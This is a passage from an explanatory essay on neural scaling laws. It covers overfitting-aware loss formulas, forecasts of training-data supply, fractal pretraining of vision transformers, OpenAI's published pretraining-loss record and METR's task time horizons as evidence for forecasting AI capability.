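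However, Hoffmann's formula can't represent overfitting. With fixed data, it predicts that a larger model is always at least slightly better, whereas ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16 when trained on ImageNet alone. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for this by treating the number of distinct examples $D$ separately from the total number seen, $T$, which counts repeats:

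$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a choice among 100 categories, it is $\ln 100$, or about 4.61. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The first term of $h$ is large when the model is too small, the second when training is too short, and the third when the model is too large for the number of distinct examples. More passes over the same data reduce only the second term.

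For a fixed dataset there is therefore a best model size. With very long training, setting the derivative of the remaining two terms to zero gives

$$N^{*} \propto D^{\,\delta/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

In Bryant and Liu's experiments on handwritten digits, the best network for 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse. Bryant and Liu also trained ResNets on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. The constants fitted to those runs imply that ten times as many images would justify a network almost 40 times as large, though the uncertainty is wide.

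The formula was tested by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. For CIFAR-100 losses on the largest dataset, predicted from smaller ones, its typical error was about 8%, compared with 20% for Hoffmann's formula and 13% for one that Muennighoff and colleagues designed for repeated data. Across nine sets of experiments, this formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. This is good evidence that separating distinct from repeated examples improves predictions.

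The evidence that oversized models raise the loss is less consistent. The exponent $\gamma$ controls this effect, and it was 0.11 for CIFAR-100 but 0.03 for short children's stories and zero for a physics simulation. When $\gamma$ is that small, a larger model uses more compute but hardly raises the loss. The image experiments were also tiny by current standards and included no vision transformers. Bryant and Liu acknowledge that the constants could change with the training recipe, which includes augmentation and regularisation.

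They then asked how to split a fixed budget between data and compute. The table shows their solution for a language model as the price of a token rises relative to the price of an arithmetic operation.

| Source of data | Price ratio | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share spent on data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| Web text | $10^{10}$ | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
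| Licensed text | $10^{12}$ | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| Experts or simulations | $10^{13}$ | 0.21 billion | 0.86 billion | 1,250 | 86% |

As data becomes more expensive, the best model gets smaller and trains for longer. The model in the last row has a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the one in the first and processes about a trillion tokens, three times as many. Bryant and Liu assumed the constants for overfitting instead of measuring them, so the numbers of passes are only illustrative. The trend toward smaller models contradicts the strategy of training ever-larger models on a fixed stock of data. Which is right at the scale of 300 trillion tokens depends on the size of $\gamma$ at that scale, which nobody has measured.

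### Video and other kinds of data

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Villalobos and colleagues counted each second as one image, or 30 tokens, and assumed ten years of uploads. They then scaled up from YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. Their stated inputs give about three times that. With either figure, video would delay a shortage by a few years at most at the current growth in demand.

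As with the images a child has seen, the count depends on what is treated as a new image. One image a second is high for a lecture filmed with a fixed camera and may be too low for a football match. More video would be easy to produce. Manufacturers made about seven billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce around 1,000 times as much video as the web holds.

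Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that training on several kinds of data together can improve performance on each, but they found no scaling law for estimating how many words of useful text an hour of video could replace. Genomics and astronomy produce even more data, perhaps $10^{18}$ tokens, but much of it is noise or repetition, and its value for training language models is unknown.

### Selected data

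Better data selection lets a model learn more from each example, but the measured gains for language models are modest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the compute saving at no more than threefold and calls the estimate highly uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues cite one selection method that helped less than tripling the dataset would, and another that helped about as much as adding 20% more data. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, even a threefold gain in data delays a shortage by only 15 months.

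Data selection has helped more with particular image tasks, such as reading charts or recognising landmarks. But it also uses up the supply of images faster. DINOv3's developers, for example, kept only about a tenth of their 17 billion images. A forecast that includes the benefit of selection should also account for the discarded data.

### Generated data

There is no obvious limit on how much data models can generate. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Mixing human-written text with the generated text reduces this problem. Training on generated data has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in games, mathematics and programming.

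In an early experiment on images, Nakashima, Kataoka and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?*, pretrained DeiT on fractals instead of photographs. Fractals are patterns that repeat their own shape at smaller scales. A program drew each one by repeatedly applying simple geometric transformations. Each set of transformation parameters defined a category, so the program produced the labels along with the images. It made 1,000 images per category by slightly changing the parameters, reflecting the images and varying the brush shape. The table shows accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on photographs.

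| Pretraining images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.3 | 57.7 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
| Smooth random noise | 94.5 | 77.8 | 62.3 | 96.1 |
| Random curves | 96.7 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 98.5 |
| Fractals, 1,000 categories | 96.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Fractals, 10,000 categories | 97.6 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 98.8 |

Pretraining on ImageNet gave 98.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 0.4 points more than pretraining on the best fractals. So a vision transformer can learn a lot that helps it recognise photographs before it has seen any. Even pretraining on random noise gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, which suggests that pretraining mainly taught the network general skills such as detecting edges and relating neighbouring patches. The 2026 experiments with simulated retinal waves fit this explanation.

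The 78.3% baseline, however, exaggerates the value of fractals. Touvron and colleagues had already reached 97.5% by training DeiT-B on CIFAR-10 alone for up to 7,200 epochs, so long training on the real images could provide much of what fractals contributed there. Fractals also don't show what a beagle or a wormsnake looks like, so generating billions more would not teach a model those categories.

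### From data-hungry transformers to a data shortage

The 2020 vision transformer results can seem to imply that a data shortage will stall progress. The argument is that transformers need more examples than older networks and laboratories keep making them larger, while people produce new data slowly.

The choice of architecture makes almost no difference to this argument. Convolutional networks and transformers need similar amounts of data when trained with the same modern recipe, and getting the best results from NFNets also required increasing model size and training length in roughly equal proportion. Demand for data would therefore keep growing even if convolutional networks replaced every transformer.

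Larger models benefit from more data, which supports the forecasts well for text. For images, the benefit depends on what the extra examples contain. Barseghyan and colleagues' satellite models did slightly worse with a larger number of distinct images. Measuring the stock of data in images or tokens gives a near-copy of a familiar scene the same weight as the first picture of a rare animal.

Novelty alone doesn't make an example useful either. A new fractal is unlike any earlier image, but a model can't learn to write Telugu captions from it. A model trained on Fan and colleagues' chart and document images read charts better than one trained on a far larger mixed collection. Whether data is short therefore depends on the task, and a single date for all images doesn't reflect that.

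The claim that supply is limited is strongest for human-written text, because the forecast date moves by no more than a few years even if the estimates of stock and demand are both badly wrong. The claim is much weaker for ordinary photographs, because scores on standard tests stopped improving at one per cent or less of the estimated stock. Some kinds of data are already scarce: Maori captions were too rare to learn from even among 100 billion image-caption pairs, and medical scans need expert labels that cost far more than web pages. Developers in those fields already have to choose between buying more examples and making more passes over the ones they have.

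## Predicting capability from scaling curves

Anyone forecasting the abilities of future AI systems from image-recognition results has to assume that the curve relating error to scale continues beyond the largest runs measured, that compute and data keep growing, that training methods stay the same or improve predictably, and that lower error brings the ability of interest. Image experiments provide much of the evidence on whether the curves continue. The best recent evidence on the other three assumptions is a record of language-model training that OpenAI published in November 2026.

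### Testing a formula on larger runs

A close fit to past runs is weak evidence that a formula will predict larger ones. An extra adjustable constant never makes the best fit worse, even if it captures only noise, and two formulas can agree over the measured range but diverge beyond it. A better test is to fit the formula to the smaller runs and compare its predictions with the results of the largest ones.

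In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued for testing scaling laws by how well they predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. Their estimation method extrapolated more accurately than earlier methods on image classification, translation, language modelling and tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. They also released 90 tasks so that other researchers can repeat the comparison. Some of the apparent unpredictability of scaling had therefore come from poor estimation. But the larger runs in such a test come from the same experiments as the smaller ones, so it provides little evidence about scaling with a new kind of data or training.

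Later image experiments gave mixed results. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the largest CIFAR-100 runs fairly well. Barseghyan and colleagues fitted a formula to short runs, and it worked for satellite images but not for ImageNet.

Han and colleagues proposed a way to carry a scaling law from one dataset to another. It depends on $\rho$, the share of useful information that survives when the data become coarser, for instance when a program rounds off measurements. Their formula adds $\rho$ to Hoffmann's:

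$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,\rho^{-\nu} + E + \kappa(1-\rho)^{\mu}.$$

If no information is lost, $\rho = 1$ and the formula reduces to the original. Otherwise, the model needs more examples to reach the same precision, and the error floor rises, which more examples cannot offset.

The formula was tested on noisy hospital measurements, starting from clean ones, and on hospital discharge notes, starting from ordinary web text. For the notes, medical writing was treated as web text with a smaller vocabulary and more stock phrases, and $\rho$ was estimated from how much a compression program could shrink each kind of text.

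| Prediction | $\rho$ | Data exponent, predicted | Measured | Floor, predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy measurements | 0.75 | 0.296 | 0.284 | 2.78 | 2.65 |
| Noisier | 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Noisiest | 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.193 | 4.78 | 5.14 |
| Discharge notes | 0.54 | 0.321 | 0.325 | 4.00 | 4.41 |

Han and colleagues report errors within 3% for the exponent, but these figures give errors of 1.3% to 5.5%, which is still accurate enough to be useful. For the discharge notes, the predicted floor was 9% too low, compared with 23% for an earlier formula that keeps the floor fixed.

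The method does not extend from images to text. Han and colleagues know of no natural transformation between the two, and image and text losses probably can't be compared. A scaling law fitted to images may suggest the shape of a language model's curve, but the curve's constants have to come from language models.

### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the post included the company's own figures since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, the loss over $n$ tokens is

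$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

also called log-perplexity. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% has losses of 0.69, 0.92 and 1.20 on them, or 0.94 on average.

The test text was a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, held out from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

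Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest, unreleased model from the fit.

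The decline during the slow period was uneven. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) then shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was an exception, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same a year later. Part of the acceleration was therefore a return to a level OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5. The sevenfold ratio also compares a slope over several years with one over less than a year, so a few more models could change the recent slope a lot.

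### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

Suppose the loss follows $L = E + aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is the floor, and compute $C$ grows by a factor $g$ every year. The loss then falls each year at a rate of

$$b \ln g \times (L - E).$$

As $L$ approaches $E$, this rate shrinks. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a curve that flattens, and OpenAI's became steeper.

The loss was almost the same just before and just after the breakpoint, so $L - E$ can't explain a sevenfold change in slope. If the exponent is constant, $\ln g$ has to become about seven times as large. Here $C$ stands for effective compute, which includes the benefit of better methods and data. If effective compute had grown 4.1-fold a year before 2026, it would have to grow about 22,000-fold a year afterwards. If it had grown only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 18-fold a year. The acceleration is therefore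 less surprising if OpenAI scaled up slowly before 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it scaled up very little. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with far more compute available than its earlier models had used. gw calls this the null hypothesis and doesn't claim to have established it. It explains both the long plateau and the steep fall, and requires no sudden change in how fast researchers work.

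Others think AI itself is speeding up the research. OpenAI expects that AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that wouldn't explain the fall in loss already recorded. AI assistance could also have contributed in 2026, but the loss record would look much the same whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

The curve may also partly reflect how it was measured, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Models that train on more code will also predict code better without necessarily improving elsewhere. A change in how models split text into tokens could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it came in 2024, too early to explain the break in 2026.

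Figures from Anthropic make it less likely that the acceleration is only an artefact of OpenAI's test. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a sharply lower loss for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. It also quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations each. That is less than about a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra, so larger runs are probably not the whole explanation at Anthropic, although McCandlish's statement does not cover the November model.

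### What the record cannot separate

OpenAI published the losses without the training compute, dataset sizes or methods behind them. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, a forecaster can't tell whether a lower loss came from more compute or a better training method.

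The unknown floor on loss makes the problem worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged. We can estimate its effect using the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 if we assume, as in the forecasts of data supply, that reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.15}$.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed, compared with GPT-4 |
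| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.6 | 80 times |
| 0.7 | 4,000 times |

The exponent comes from general text and may differ for code. The published losses could still reflect either a modest increase in compute or a huge improvement in methods and data.

Controlled experiments can separate some of these causes, though so far only at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. They compared the models on question-answering tests because measuring loss on one fixed text would have favoured the dataset most similar to that text.

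Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new model designs may have been to make very large runs possible. These results therefore can't show how much each factor contributed to OpenAI's gains. They also make it risky to assume that future methods will improve at a steady rate, since progress may depend heavily on finding better data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is less worried about methods whose benefits grow with scale, because if companies remeasure progress every few months, compute changes little between measurements and its growth adds little to the estimate.

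### Lower loss and greater ability

Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can greatly improve how well a model solves problems without improving its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

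| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differed by 22 points but had almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

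The gap between pretraining loss and capability also appears over time. Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 147 on its capability index in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 in December, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. Someone forecasting capability from loss alone would have expected almost no progress in 2025.

Loss is still informative when combined with other measurements. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on the underlying pretrained model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open models. The results hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection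 that a code test favours recent models.

Ivanov's 90% describes the fit to models already released and, like any good fit, may not hold for later ones. It also comes from a period when laboratories were free to improve both stages of training, and the balance between the stages could shift if progress on one stage stalled. But the two stages mattered about equally for the released models, and an error curve from image pretraining corresponds to only one of them.

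Different abilities improve at different rates. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a fourth, which was based on programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

The loss doesn't show which abilities will come next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the 2026 slope, or in about three years at the earlier one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a strong objection to using the curve to predict when particular abilities will arrive, but the curve can still be a useful sign that general progress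 is continuing.

### Task time horizons

METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. David Rein of METR discusses the measure in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode that uses Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes as an example. The model succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a person that long, though it doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

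METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which horizons for recent models doubled about every 3.5 months. In November 2026, METR estimated that horizons on its mostly software tasks doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

An image-accuracy curve could not have supplied that rate, because it contains no measure of task length. A forecaster would have to add a rule for converting accuracy into hours, and any such rule needs evidence of its own. For example, suppose a task consists of independent steps, each with a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, and one failure ruins the task. The number of steps a model completes half the time is

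$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error on each step doubles the horizon. Under the scaling law that Zhai and colleagues fitted to fine-tuned vision transformers, halving the reducible error takes about seven times the compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 17 months. Adding algorithmic progress at the pace Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition shortens the doubling time to about ten months, which is still nearly three times METR's figure.

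Even this assumes that the error can fall to zero. With the 9% floor from the same law, no model would get beyond about seven steps. Neither result is a serious forecast, because the conversion rule is invented and real agents can notice and correct their mistakes. Both results depend heavily on assumptions that image experiments never tested.

Language-model loss doesn't predict how fast time horizons grow either. Horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months when the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is almost the same, after a year in which the loss fell seven times as fast. The comparison is rough, since METR's trend includes other companies' models and the periods overlap. But if a fixed drop in loss always doubled the horizon, the doubling time should have become noticeably shorter.

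### The case for extrapolating trends

Despite these problems, assuming that a measured trend will continue has often worked better than predicting that it is about to stop. Sun and colleagues, and later Smith and colleagues, found that convolutional networks kept improving where earlier results had levelled off. Epoch AI's first forecast was that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Raschka argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, and OpenAI's 2026 losses support that view.

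Time horizons allow a rough comparison of forecasts. In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about one hour for the best models. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. A forecast of no further progress would have kept it at one hour. METR's November report gives up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Compared with that figure, the trend forecast was too low by about two doublings and the no-progress forecast by almost five.

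A broad trend can continue after a narrower one fails, because developers change what they work on. When OpenAI's pretraining gains stalled, reinforcement learning kept its models improving. Progress across the industry can also be smoother than progress at any one company. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the capability index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later. The overall frontier did not speed up twice, because a different company was leading it each time.

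These successes favour extrapolating the quantity of interest directly, over a period that is short compared with the record of past measurements. A forecast of how long a software task models will manage next year should start from measured time horizons and allow for the trend to speed up or slow down. Image scaling curves are useful for questions closer to what they measured, such as how much a larger vision encoder would gain from more photographs. Even then, forecasters should check the formula against the largest runs before relying on it.
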